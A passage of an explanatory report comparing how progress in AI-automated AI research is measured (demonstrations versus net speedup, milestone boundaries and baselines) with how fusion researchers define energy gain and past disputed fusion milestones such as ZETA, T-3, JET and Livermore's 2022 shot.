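# Milestones for AI-automated AI research: telling demonstrations from net speedup, with lessons from fusion energy

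## What automating AI research means, and why fusion's history is relevant

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. AI companies now hand growing parts of that work to AI systems, mostly to coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that write code, run it and respond to the results. AI R&D automation means using AI systems in this way, for anything from writing code to choosing research directions. Whether automation speeds up AI progress is much harder to measure than how much of the work AI systems do. Physicists trying to get energy from nuclear fusion have faced a similar difficulty for decades. They want to get more energy out than they put in, and the same experiment can pass or fail that test depending on which inputs they count.

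Definitions of "automation" differ on whether it must speed up research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D, so an AI system that did half the work without speeding anything up would not count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean only that AI carries out parts of the research process, whether or not progress gets faster. The second definition is more useful for studying whether automation speeds up research, because it doesn't assume the answer.

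The answer matters now because companies and governments have begun to tie safety decisions to it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. It also said the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. That same month, the US congressman Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Somebody would have to decide when such a ban applies. If regulators mistake an impressive result for real acceleration, they will respond to acceleration that isn't happening. They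 could also miss real acceleration. The experts whom Toner and colleagues gathered worried that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside it.

### Six phases of the work

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks, using a database called O\*NET for American jobs. Its entry for computer research scientists begins with analyzing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anyone in the industry. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is more detailed, listing more than sixty tasks in six phases. The activities in the table come from that list and from Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), which draws on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their working days.

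| Phase | What it covers | One activity |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to start, what to continue, where to put people and computing power | Choosing whether to try a training recipe at full scale after it worked in a small test |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Turning a hunch about a model's structure into a plan of experiments |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code that makes the structural change |
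| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware | Watching a training run and rescuing it when something fails |
| Analyze | Results of experiments, behavior of models | Working out whether the results confirm the hunch |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Writing a memo on what the team learned |

AI has not entered these phases evenly. In 2024 all eight of Owen's interviewees expected the next five years of automation to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analyzing results. They told Owen that high-level planning takes relatively little of a researcher's time but is crucial to how productive a project is. OpenAI has since sorted its own agents' output into Epoch AI's phases. Every category grew between January and August 2026, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. Planning would look small by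 this measure whoever did it, because a decision about what to run can fit in a sentence, while the code to run it fills thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence that planning has been automated less than implementation.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close human direction; at 4, it does most of the task under human supervision. Epoch AI says the ratings are subjective. They also mostly describe who does the work, so a task could move from 3 to 4 without being finished any sooner. And the list describes research as humans do it. AI systems might not need memos, or might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, and a count of automated tasks would not reflect this.

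### Demonstration and net speedup

A demonstration is a result showing that an AI system can do a research task at least once under stated conditions, regardless of the resources used or the number of failed attempts. Net speedup is how much faster research gets done than it would without AI, after counting all the added time, money and computing power.

A hypothetical example shows how a real demonstration can fail to produce a net speedup. A team wants to know whether a new way of ordering training data helps a model learn. One researcher, working without AI, would need ten working days to build the test, run it and trust the answer. An AI agent builds and runs the test overnight, which is a real demonstration. But the team had launched twelve agents, and eleven of them returned results that were wrong or useless. The researcher spent two days writing instructions for the agents, five days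 working out which of the twelve reports to believe, and four days rewriting the good code to work with everybody else's. This took eleven days, one more than working without AI, though a press release about the overnight result could still be accurate. The team also used twelve runs' worth of computing power where the researcher would have needed one, while another project waited for the machines.

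The eleven days are overhead, which is time spent on using AI that the headline result leaves out. This overhead can shrink, because the instructions will already exist when the team next asks a similar question, and the work will then take nine days with AI instead of ten without it. So a demonstration is evidence, sometimes very good evidence, of what may become possible, but it doesn't measure the net speedup that people want to infer from it.

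Real reports often have the same gap. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, a highly successful machine learning researcher said that AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, on well-chosen tasks. Someone has to choose those tasks, and the remark doesn't indicate what share of his week they make up. Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems on which developers score their models, mainly cover software engineering. They add that it is unclear how directly a better score turns into productivity once people have to fit the tool into real work.

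Conversely, AI can save researchers time on work that nobody would put in a headline. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance declined in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. No single repair would count as a milestone, but together the repairs may have saved a good deal of time.

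### What a milestone has to specify

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Her own definition of full automation is unusually explicit: AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks would fall by less than 25%. She calls the 25% arbitrary, but her definition is still a good example for testing the five things that any milestone definition in this field has to specify.

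One is the quantity measured. Cotra uses the rate of progress, which is an output, but many published figures measure inputs. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. This figure counts how long the agents ran, so an agent that runs for eight hours and makes no progress still adds a full workday. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as figures like these.

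The boundary determines which inputs and outputs enter the ratio. Suppose the ten-day test in the example is part of a forty-day project, and better agents cut the test to two days with everything counted. The test is then five times faster, but the project still takes thirty-two days, a speedup of only 1.25. Both figures are correct for the boundary they use. OpenAI expects this effect to grow as automation advances, because the tasks that are hard to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

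A speedup is measured against a baseline rate of work or progress. For net speedup, the baseline is the rate the same team would achieve in the same month with the same chips and no AI. Last year's rate is easier to obtain, because the records exist, but other things may have changed since then. In August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, and the rise went along with the spread of its coding agent, Codex. But the company notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, and more chips allow more experiments with or without agents. Cotra uses a different baseline, the company as it runs now with humans and AI together.

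Removing the humans tests whether AI can work alone, rather than how much it speeds people up. In her farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, so the machines multiply output more than tenfold. Yet without people the machines would stand idle and yields would fall by 100%. Planned Obsolescence names three stages beyond that. At "adequacy", machines can make some progress unaided. At "parity", losing the machines would hurt progress more than losing the humans, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left. AI research could see a very large net speedup before it reached even adequacy.

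Definitions leave out how long the result must last more often than any other part, and Cotra's does too. A company that fired its researchers on Monday would still have training runs in progress on Friday. When she wrote, Cotra guessed that a company staffed only by agents would get badly stuck and stop making progress within weeks. If so, the same company would pass a three-day test and fail a year-long one.

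The last question is who judges whether a milestone has been reached. No company will dismiss its staff to find out, and Planned Obsolescence concedes that adequacy may arrive unnoticed, since nobody would hand research over to systems that could barely do it. Companies usually judge the milestones they announce, as with OpenAI's research intern. Outsiders can't easily check these judgments because, according to Toner and colleagues, what they can learn depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

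### Enough fusion to follow the comparison

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. The usual fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine into helium. The helium weighs slightly less than the fuel did, and the missing mass becomes energy. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California said that the fuel must be dense enough, hot enough, and held together for long enough, which physicists call confinement. Livermore uses lasers to heat the inside of a small metal can until the fuel capsule within it implodes. The main alternative uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a thin, hot gas of charged particles, for much longer.

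Heating the fuel takes energy, so fusion researchers measure progress by energy gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat and sustain the fuel. A gain of one is breakeven. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) traces the analysis to the physicist J. D. Lawson in 1955. Lawson was looking for the conditions for a useful reactor, and he set the minimum gain at two.

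On December 5, 2022, Livermore's National Ignition Facility fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. Thomas (2022), in *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*, reports that this was the first net energy gain from fusion outside a thermonuclear explosion, and that the lasers need about 300 megajoules of electricity for each such shot. The fusion energy was therefore about 1.5 times the laser energy, but only about one percent of the electricity used. Physicists call the first ratio scientific gain and the second wall-plug gain.

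There is a good case for counting only the energy in the laser light. The facility exists mainly to help the US government check its aging nuclear warheads, and its lasers rest on 1980s technology. Physicists had doubted whether the fuel would burn, and a more efficient laser would improve the wall-plug figure without changing how the fuel burns. By Thomas's account, the speakers who announced the result were careful about what that measure left out, and Livermore's director said a power plant was a few decades of research away. In the invented example from AI research, the agent's overnight run is like the target, and the researcher's eleven days are like the laser.

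Fusion milestones have also caused trouble over how success is defined and whether it can be repeated. In August 2021 an earlier shot at the same facility achieved ignition in one sense: the reactions heated the fuel's hot center faster than it lost energy, and the burn began to spread. It did not meet the US National Academies' definition, which requires more fusion energy out than laser energy in. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) explains that the December 2022 shot did. That shot alone didn't show that Livermore could repeat the result, but by May 2025 the laboratory had passed breakeven eight times, with a best gain of 4.13.

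Fusion's history offers little guidance on setting a baseline for AI speedup. In a fusion experiment, energy in and energy out are both in joules, and instruments measure both in the same shot. Measuring a speedup means comparing what a team did with AI to what it would have done without it, which nobody can observe, and the resources used are counted in working days, dollars and computing power.

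Fusion researchers have drawn many boundaries for measuring energy gain, and they are still drawing new ones. In August 2026, the California company Pacific Fusion broke ground in New Mexico on a site for a machine meant to reach "net facility gain" by 2030. This means producing more fusion energy than all the energy initially stored in the machine, according to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion breaks ground on New Mexico facility* (2026). That test is stricter than counting only the energy that reaches the fuel, and the company says nobody has passed it yet. It still excludes the energy the site loses in charging the machine.

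## Energy gain in fusion, and where the boundary is drawn

In 1955 John Lawson was working on fusion at Harwell, the British atomic research establishment, where his colleagues were optimistic about their prospects. According to *Lawson's magic formula*, a page by ITER, the large international fusion project in France, he wanted to find out for himself how hard the task was. His report stayed secret until 1957. Physicists still start from his calculation because it gave them conditions they could check an experiment against, where before they had only a general hope of getting more energy out than they put in.

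### Lawson's energy balance

When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse, they release 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), or about 2.8 trillionths of a joule. A neutron carries off 14.1 MeV of this. It has no electric charge, so a magnetic field can't hold it, and it flies out. The other 3.5 MeV, a fifth of the total, goes to a helium nucleus, which does have a charge and can stay in the plasma and heat it. The fusion power is

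P_fusion = ¼ × n² × ⟨σv⟩ × E × V

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic meter, E is the energy from one reaction, and V is the volume. The reactivity, ⟨σv⟩, measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature. Density is squared because a reaction needs two nuclei to meet, so doubling the density quadruples the number of meetings.

The plasma also loses energy, because its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past the nuclei. This loss also grows with n², but only with the square root of the temperature. Lawson first considered an ideal reactor that traps all the helium and loses energy only as X-rays. Its plasma stays hot only if the helium heating at least matches the X-ray loss. Both grow with n², so density cancels out and only the temperature matters. Wurzel and Hsu put the temperature at which they balance at 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV, the unit fusion physicists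 use for temperature), or about 50 million degrees Celsius. Below that, the plasma radiates energy faster than the helium can heat it, at any density.

Lawson's second case is a pulse. Outside heaters bring the fuel to a temperature T at once, hold it there for a time τ and then switch off, and all the products of the reactions escape. Getting the fuel hot takes an energy of 3nTV, and the heaters also have to replace what leaves as X-rays, so

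gain = τ × P_fusion ÷ (τ × P_X-ray + 3nTV)

The energy needed to heat the fuel grows with n, but the fusion energy grows with n² times τ. Dividing each term by n²V shows that the gain depends only on the temperature and the product nτ. A very dense plasma that lasts an instant can therefore reach the same gain as a thin one that lasts for seconds.

Real plasmas also leak heat by conduction, which Lawson ignored. Wurzel and Hsu include it through the energy confinement time, τ_E, which is how long a plasma takes to leak as much heat as it contains. In a plasma that runs steadily, the heat going in has to equal the heat going out:

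absorbed heating + helium heating = X-ray loss + 3nTV ÷ τ_E

From this balance they calculate that nτ_E must be at least 2.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic meter for the fusion power to equal the heating power the fuel absorbs. Ignition, where the helium alone keeps the plasma hot, requires at least 1.6 × 10²⁰. Both minimums occur at a temperature of about 26 keV. The second figure is more than six times the first because only a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma, so at a gain of one the outside heaters still supply five times as much heat as the helium does.

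ITER's designers plan for a density of about 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter, far thinner than air. At that density, the plasma must hold its heat for a quarter of a second to reach the lower threshold and 1.6 seconds to reach the higher one. Laser fusion uses much denser fuel for a much shorter time. Wurzel and Hsu's figures for the August 2021 shot at the National Ignition Facility imply a density of around 10³¹ nuclei per cubic meter, lasting about 90 trillionths of a second.

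"Lawson criterion" has meant several thresholds. Lawson's own was a gain of two, but most physicists now use the phrase for ignition. Physics Today's *MIT tokamak Alcator C exceeds Lawson criterion* (1984) used it for the point where fusion power matches the power that keeps the plasma hot, a much lower threshold than ignition. So a claim to have passed the Lawson criterion means little unless the threshold is specified.

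### The triple product

Multiplying nτ_E by the temperature gives the triple product, nTτ_E. It is popular because a single number makes it easy to compare machines and plot decades of progress on one chart. It also rises with plasma pressure, which is proportional to density times temperature and is hard to contain with magnetic fields. For an idealized deuterium-tritium plasma, Wurzel and Hsu calculate a minimum triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV-seconds per cubic meter for a fuel gain of one and 2.9 × 10²¹ for ignition, both at about 14 keV.

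The three factors in the triple product aren't interchangeable, because nuclei fuse at a useful rate only within a certain temperature range. A machine outside that range can still have a high triple product. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, passed 10²¹ on this scale with fuel at 2.6 keV, too cold to ignite even in Lawson's ideal case. On Wurzel and Hsu's chart, it is level with the breakeven line for magnetic machines, but that line is for a plasma at about 20 keV.

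A plasma can also be too hot. The American machine TFTR holds the triple-product record for tokamaks, which are doughnut-shaped magnetic machines. It set the record in the mid-1990s with nuclei at 43 keV, but the fusion power in that shot was only 0.16 times the heating power. In 1997 the European machine JET reached a ratio of 0.63, still the best for a tokamak, with a triple product that works out about 40% lower than TFTR's.

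Wurzel and Hsu advise readers to closely examine the temperature behind any triple-product claim. They also warn that advocates of a design sometimes overstate its result by using the pulse length instead of the confinement time, τ. For laser fusion, they switch from the triple product to the gain once the fuel ignites. A capsule that burns well blows itself apart sooner, which shortens τ, so the best shots have a lower triple product than some earlier ones.

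### Four definitions of gain

All four of Wurzel and Hsu's gains describe the same plasma, with the boundary moved outward each time. The definitions use three efficiencies. η_abs is the share of the heating energy that reaches the fuel after entering the vacuum vessel or striking the target. η_heat is the share of the electricity that becomes heating energy, and η_elec is the share of the plant's outgoing heat that becomes electricity.

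| Gain | Formula | Input counted | Losses added at this boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain, Q_fuel | fusion power ÷ power absorbed by the fuel | Only the heat that gets into the fuel | None |
| Scientific gain, Q_sci | fusion power ÷ heating power delivered = η_abs × Q_fuel | Everything that enters the vessel or hits the target | Particle beams that pass straight through, laser light that bounces off, X-rays that miss the capsule |
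| Wall-plug gain, Q_wp | fusion power ÷ electric power drawn = η_heat × Q_sci | The electricity that runs the machine | Waste heat from making laser light, microwaves or particle beams |
| Engineering gain, Q_eng | electric power left for the grid ÷ electric power drawn = η_elec × η_heat × (Q_sci + 1) − 1 | The same electricity | Heat that the turbines can't turn into electricity |

The first three gains all have fusion power as the numerator and differ only in the input. Engineering gain also changes the numerator, to the electricity left over after the plant has run its own equipment. Breakeven is therefore at an engineering gain of zero, when the plant makes exactly enough electricity to run itself, instead of at one as for the other three gains.

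Wurzel and Hsu's wall-plug gain accounts for the electricity needed to assemble, confine and control the plasma as well as to heat it. For a magnetic machine, a gain based only on the heaters will therefore be higher than theirs. They regard a wall-plug gain of one as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew.

The choice of boundary matters more for some types of machine than for others. In magnetic fusion, the fuel absorbs about 90% of the heating, so fuel gain and scientific gain are nearly equal, and researchers often write a plain Q for either. When lasers heat a metal can around the fuel capsule, as at Livermore, less than 1% of the laser energy reaches the fuel. Fuel gain is then more than a hundred times scientific gain, so a plain Q is ambiguous.

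### The December 2022 shot at each boundary

Livermore first announced a yield of 3.15 megajoules (MJ) from 2.05 MJ of laser light. The peer-reviewed paper, *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024), reports 3.1 ± 0.16 MJ. The physicists calculate the yield by counting neutrons. One method is to place pieces of very pure metal near the target and measure how radioactive the neutrons make them. They counted 1.12 × 10¹⁸ neutrons, one for each fusion reaction. Each reaction released 17.6 MeV, for a total of about 3.16 MJ, so the published figures agree well within the error.

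The laser light doesn't touch the fuel. The heated can gives off X-rays, which blast away the outside of a diamond capsule, and the capsule's recoil crushes the fuel. Energy goes missing at every stage, so each stage offers a different boundary:

| Boundary | Energy in | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | about 0.018 MJ | 173 |
| Capsule | about 0.26 MJ | 12 |
| Target (scientific gain) | 2.05 MJ | 1.5 |
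| Electricity for the laser (wall-plug gain) | about 300 MJ | 0.01 |

Abu-Shawareb and colleagues report the fuel and capsule gains, and dividing the yield by each gain gives the energies listed beside them. These figures match other estimates. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) quotes Michael Campbell, who led the facility's construction until 1999, as estimating that around 250 kilojoules reached the capsule and that the gain there was around ten.

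The scientific gain is the 3.1 MJ fusion yield divided by the 2.05 MJ of laser energy, or 1.51, and it would still be 1.43 if the true yield were at the bottom of the error range. The wall-plug figure is less certain. It is 1.0% if the shot used 300 MJ from the grid, but Abu-Shawareb and colleagues write that the facility typically uses 100 times the laser energy, which would be 205 MJ and give 1.5%. By either estimate, the machine used at least 66 times as much energy as the fusion released. Even the 300 MJ estimate covers only the electricity that fires the laser, not the days of refrigeration that the frozen fuel layer needs before a shot.

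The facility has no turbine, so we can only estimate what its engineering gain would have been. The 3.1 MJ of fusion energy and the 2.05 MJ of laser energy both end up as heat. A steam plant that turned 40% of that heat into electricity would have recovered about 2 MJ of the 300 MJ, for an engineering gain of −0.99.

The same shot therefore had a gain of 173 or 0.01, depending on where the boundary is drawn, and both figures are correct. The laboratory has done much better since, but the gain still varies widely with the boundary. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) gives the record as 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light. That is a gain of about 400 at the fuel, 4.1 at the target and, if the laser still draws 300 MJ, just under 0.03 at the wall plug.

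### How much gain a power plant needs

Suppose a plant runs steadily and its heaters deliver one unit of power to the plasma. The fusion power is then Q_sci units. The heating power doesn't vanish, since it also leaves the plasma as heat, so the total coming out is Q_sci + 1. The generators turn a share η_elec of this into electricity. To deliver their one unit, the heaters need 1 ÷ η_heat units of electricity. The plant has something left to sell only if

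η_elec × (Q_sci + 1) > 1 ÷ η_heat

which is the same as

Q_sci > 1 ÷ (η_elec × η_heat) − 1

Lawson's threshold of two comes from this formula. He assumed that a third of the heat would become useful energy, which gives 3 − 1 = 2 if the heaters are perfectly efficient. Real heaters lose energy, which raises the threshold. For magnetic machines, Wurzel and Hsu take 70% as a typical heater efficiency and assume that a standard steam cycle converts 40% of the heat to electricity, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 0.28 − 1, or about 2.6. For lasers, they take a heater efficiency of 10%, and the threshold is 24 with the same steam cycle.

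The table gives the scientific gain at which a plant generates just enough electricity to run itself. Steam plants convert roughly 30 to 40% of heat into electricity (Wurzel 2026, *Fusion Physics · Part 1*). The 80% column is for more exotic fuels, which release nearly all their energy in charged particles that a plant might turn directly into electricity.

| Heating efficiency | 30% of heat to electricity | 40% | 80% |
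|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68% (Livermore's laser, December 2022) | 487 | 365 | 182 |
| 10% | 32 | 24 | 11.5 |
| 20% | 15.7 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Only the product of the two efficiencies matters, so doubling either one has the same effect. A designer will usually find more room for improvement in the lower one. With a 10% efficient laser and a 40% efficient steam cycle, raising the laser's efficiency by ten percentage points cuts the required gain from 24 to 11.5, while raising the steam cycle's by the same amount cuts it only to 19.

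The bottom right of the table shows plants selling electricity with less fusion power than heating power. This is possible if a plant can recover nearly all of its heating energy and use it again, because it then needs only a small amount of fusion to produce surplus electricity. Wurzel and Hsu's example recovers 95% of the energy as electricity and turns 90% of that electricity back into heating. At a scientific gain of only 0.5, its engineering gain is about 0.3. A scientific gain of one is therefore neither enough for a power plant nor, in principle, necessary. It is a physics milestone, and what it means for a plant depends on the machinery around the plasma.

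A plant that generates only enough electricity to run itself has none to sell. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that the wall-plug gain, Q_sci × η_heat, should be at least 10. This works out to a scientific gain of about 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers. *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion* (2024), a design study for a new laser, gives the required gain for laser fusion as 30 to 100.

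Wurzel's article gives two example plants for readers to work through, both of which convert 40% of their heat to electricity. The first is a laser plant that fires a 2 MJ pulse every second, with a 10% efficient laser and a scientific gain of 100. Each shot releases 200 MJ of fusion energy, for a total of 202 MJ of heat, which becomes 80.8 MJ of electricity. The laser uses 20 MJ of that, leaving 60.8 MJ per second, or 60.8 megawatts (MW), for the grid. The second is a magnetic plant with 50 MW of heating, 50% efficient heaters and a scientific gain of 10. It produces 550 MW of heat and 220 MW of electricity, of which the heaters use 100 MW and 120 MW goes to the grid. The magnetic plant supplies about twice as much power to the grid with a tenth of the scientific gain, although it uses a larger share of its own electricity.

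These sums leave out the power a real plant needs to run pumps, cooling and other equipment. They also leave out the lithium blanket that most designs put around the plasma to breed more tritium. Reactions in the blanket add roughly 15% to the heat.

### Why the scientific gain still matters

The 2022 result has value despite a wall-plug gain of 1%. The experimenters wanted to know whether fuel in a laboratory could heat itself faster than it cooled and go on to burn. Wall-plug gain compares the energy the machine makes with the energy it uses, which has no bearing on that question.

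In 2016 even the US government agency that funds the facility questioned whether the laser could ever reach ignition. Between August 2021 and December 2022, Livermore's team raised the laser energy by 8% and made the capsule about 7% thicker, and the yield more than doubled, from 1.3 to 3.1 MJ. Such a jump is expected near a threshold, where a little more heat makes the fuel burn faster, which produces more heat. As a share of the electricity the laser drew, the yield rose from about 0.4% to 1%, which could easily be mistaken for little progress.

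Separating the two measures also shows which part needs work. At Livermore's panel on the December 2022 shot, Tammy Ma said that newer laser designs reached about 20% efficiency (Rev, *Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Panel Discussion Transcript*, 2022). If such a laser could deliver the same pulse, that shot would have drawn about 10 MJ and had a wall-plug gain of 0.3. The 8.6 MJ record would have reached 0.83, nearly breakeven, with no change to the target.

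That "if" is a large assumption, because the fuel's performance depends on the laser. Before the 2022 shot, the team debated a laser setting equivalent to five trillionths of a meter, and nobody has shown that an efficient laser firing every second could be as precise. Even with a 20% efficient laser, a plant with a 40% efficient steam cycle needs a target gain of 11.5, nearly three times the record, before it has any electricity to sell. The scientific result is therefore good evidence that the fuel can burn, but much weaker evidence that a plant is close.

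Even a good wall-plug gain wouldn't show that a laser fusion plant is practical, because the energy ratio for a single shot doesn't depend on how often the machine can fire or what each target costs. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) lists both among the unsolved problems of laser fusion, which needs cheap targets and powerful lasers that fire about once a second. At one shot per second, a plant would use 86,400 targets a day. In 2022, Livermore took seven months to make a fuel capsule and about two more weeks to assemble the target around it.

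## Disputed fusion milestones from 1958 to the present

Three years after Lawson wrote his report, his laboratory announced that it had probably achieved fusion, then retracted the claim. Fusion researchers have argued about milestones ever since. Sometimes the measurement was wrong, but more often it was right and people misunderstood what it measured, which is also the main risk with milestones for AI research.

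### ZETA's neutrons

ZETA, at Harwell, was the largest fusion machine of its day. It drove a strong electric current through a ring of deuterium gas, which heated and squeezed the gas. The name stood for Zero Energy Thermonuclear Assembly, because nobody expected it to release more energy than it used. Its builders only wanted to produce enough fusion reactions to measure, which they would detect by the neutrons released.

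On August 30, 1957, about two weeks after it started up, ZETA produced around a million neutrons in a pulse. Light from impurities in the gas suggested a temperature of one to five million degrees. The neutron count was within a factor of two of what physicists would expect from fusion at that temperature. American physicists who visited Harwell that winter thought there was a "major probability" that the neutrons came from fusion.

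The claim was specifically about thermonuclear fusion, in which nuclei fuse because the whole plasma is hot and they collide at random. An unstable plasma can also create strong electric fields that accelerate a few nuclei in one direction, as a particle accelerator would. Some of these nuclei fuse when they hit others, releasing the same kind of neutrons as thermonuclear fusion. This is a much less promising way to make power because, as Wurzel and Hsu note, fast nuclei in a beam usually slow down long before they fuse. Such neutrons had already misled American and Soviet researchers.

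John Cockcroft, who ran Harwell, knew about this problem. At a press conference on January 24, 1958, he said that nobody had definitely proved where the neutrons came from. Reporters kept pressing him, and eventually he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from fusion. The newspapers reported that Britain had achieved fusion.

Harwell had not measured which way the neutrons were going. Cockcroft said there were too few of them to try, but Basil Rose, who worked on a particle accelerator in the same hangar, had a sensitive enough detector. In February and March, Rose found that the neutrons favored one direction. When he had ZETA's current reversed, the preferred direction reversed too. Neutrons from a hot plasma would have had no preferred direction, so the electric current was producing them. Cockcroft published a retraction on May 16.

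The neutron count was never in doubt. Harwell's two pieces of evidence agreed, but unlike Rose's test, neither could distinguish a hot plasma from an accidental particle accelerator. Neutrons were still a useful sign of fusion when other measurements ruled out an accelerator, and later in 1958 the Scylla I machine at Los Alamos produced thermonuclear neutrons.

### T-3 and the visiting thermometer

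At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, Soviet physicists said that their T-3 tokamak had reached 10 million degrees and held its heat for more than 10 milliseconds. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes these results as ten times better than any other machine's. The Soviet team had measured the temperature indirectly, and after ZETA many physicists distrusted indirect measurements. Lyman Spitzer, the Princeton physicist who had been among the first to doubt ZETA's temperatures, was openly skeptical again.

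Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet work, invited a British team to bring its own instrument to Moscow. The team came from Culham, the laboratory that had taken over Britain's fusion research, and measured the plasma's temperature by shining a laser through it. Laser light has a single known wavelength, and moving electrons in the plasma scatter some of the light and shift its wavelength slightly. Hotter electrons move faster and spread the wavelengths more widely, so the width of the spread gives the temperature. Derek Robinson, one of the team, had already used the technique on ZETA, according to Connor and Windsor's *Derek Robinson* (2011).

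T-3's generators shook the floor so badly that the team struggled to set up the laser. ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War* dates the breakthrough to July 22, 1969, when Robinson wrote in his notebook that the reading indicated 1 keV, about 12 million degrees. The team's paper, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), reports temperatures from 0.1 to 1 keV and agreement with other techniques wherever a direct comparison was possible. Laboratories around the world then rushed to build tokamaks.

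The British result was convincing because skeptics had measured the same machine with their own equipment, using a different physical effect. But the laser measured the temperature of the electrons, and only the nuclei fuse. Wurzel and Hsu's tables list T-3 discharges with an electron temperature of 1.05 keV, a nuclear temperature of 0.3 keV and a confinement time of 3 milliseconds. T-3 was far ahead of its rivals, but its fuel was still much too cold for a power plant.

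### JET's 0.67 and JT-60's 1.25

In 1997 JET, the European tokamak in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from real deuterium-tritium fuel. Published figures for the gain differ, even though the shot was carefully measured. ITER gives 0.67, dividing the 16 megawatts by 24 megawatts of heating. Wurzel and Hsu give about 0.62 because they count 26 megawatts of heating power entering the vessel.

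The following year, the team running Japan's JT-60 tokamak reported an "equivalent" gain of about 1.25, where 1 is breakeven. The team measured a plasma of deuterium alone and calculated how much fusion power it would have produced if half the fuel had been tritium. Deuterium and tritium fuse roughly a hundred times as readily as deuterium by itself, but most tokamaks run without tritium because it is radioactive and scarce, and the neutrons it produces make the machine radioactive too.

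The extrapolation had some basis, since Wurzel and Hsu's figures put the triple product of the 1998 JT-60 shot about a fifth above that of JET's record shot, and at a more suitable temperature. But the calculation assumes that the plasma would have stayed as hot, dense and well confined with tritium in it, and nobody tested that on JT-60. Fusion researchers have mostly not counted the figure. Wurzel and Hsu's table of scientific gains includes only fusion energy that an experiment released, so it omits JT-60. ITER's *FAQs*, updated in 2026, still say that no magnetic machine has reached a gain of one and that JET holds the record.

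JET's figure caused a different misunderstanding. In a 2008 book on fusion, the science journalist Charles Seife wrote that JET got 6 watts out for every 10 it put in, and many other reporters read the number the same way. Steven Krivit, publisher of the website New Energy Times, had believed it too. In 2014, he asked JET's press office how much electricity the whole machine used. He reports in *The ITER Power Amplification Myth* (2017) that the answer was at least 700 megawatts. The fusion power was therefore about 2% of the electricity JET used.

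Krivit then wrote to the 20 members of the committee that advises the US Department of Energy on fusion. Six replied, and none knew JET's total electricity use. The committee's chair called the power that didn't heat the plasma "extraneous quantities". This view is reasonable for a plasma physicist, since JET's purpose was to study plasma, but it meant the people best placed to correct the journalists didn't have the number they needed.

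JET later set world records for fusion energy that were easy to misread, releasing 59 megajoules in one shot in 2021 and 69 megajoules in another in 2023. The gains were only 0.33 and 0.37, little more than half the 1997 figure, but these shots released more energy because they lasted longer. Wurzel and Hsu point out that JET's team was testing long pulses for ITER and wasn't trying for a record gain.

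### Livermore's "fuel gain"

In October 2013, news reports said that the National Ignition Facility had reached "scientific break-even". Its best shot, that September, had released about 14 kilojoules of fusion energy from 1.8 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 0.0078 by the usual definition. The break-even claim was based on comparing the fusion energy with the much smaller energy of the imploding fuel.

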